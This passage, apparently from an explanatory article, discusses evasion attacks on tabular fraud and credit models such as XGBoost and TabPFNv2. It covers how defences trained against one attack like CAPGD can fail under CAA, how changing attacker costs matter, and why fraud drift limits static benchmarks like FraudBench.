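The same tests included undefended tree ensembles. CAA cut XGBoost's recall on credit from 67.9% to 10.3% and a random forest's from 64.6% to 27.5%. Tree models can therefore need a defence too, at least on Lending Club's data. They have no context to change and no gradients for PGD, so an approach like Feedzai's suits them better.

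### When the attacker changes

A model that has learned to resist one attack algorithm can look robust if it is tested only against that algorithm. Djilani and colleagues also changed TabPFNv2's context using CAPGD alone. On phishing, the resulting model kept 94.7% under CAPGD, up from 47.6% without the defence. Under CAA it kept 25.9%, almost the same as the undefended model.

The same caution applies to FraudBench's gains, because Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with the same attack, CAPGD. Their Lending Club result may also hold against MOEVA or a longer search, but they haven't tested this. TabularBench uses a stronger attack, but Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't include attacks designed around each defence. New attacks also keep appearing, such as the diffusion-based one by Dogoulis and colleagues, which follows the credit rules more closely than CAPGD does.

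The prices attackers pay can also change. If cards cost $20, training a model against a $10 budget leaves out attacks that involve a complete change of card. If the price then falls to $8, a thief with the same budget can carry out those attacks. The bank would have to notice the new price, retrain the model and accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

Fraud also changes over time. Zeng and colleagues treat their data as static, so FraudBench can't measure how long a defence lasts. Melo and colleagues tested on later payments, but only over six weeks and against the same kinds of changes as in training. They suggest a further experiment using data in which fraudsters are known to have changed their methods, with a model trained before the change. This would test whether simulated attacks prepare a model for what fraudsters do next.
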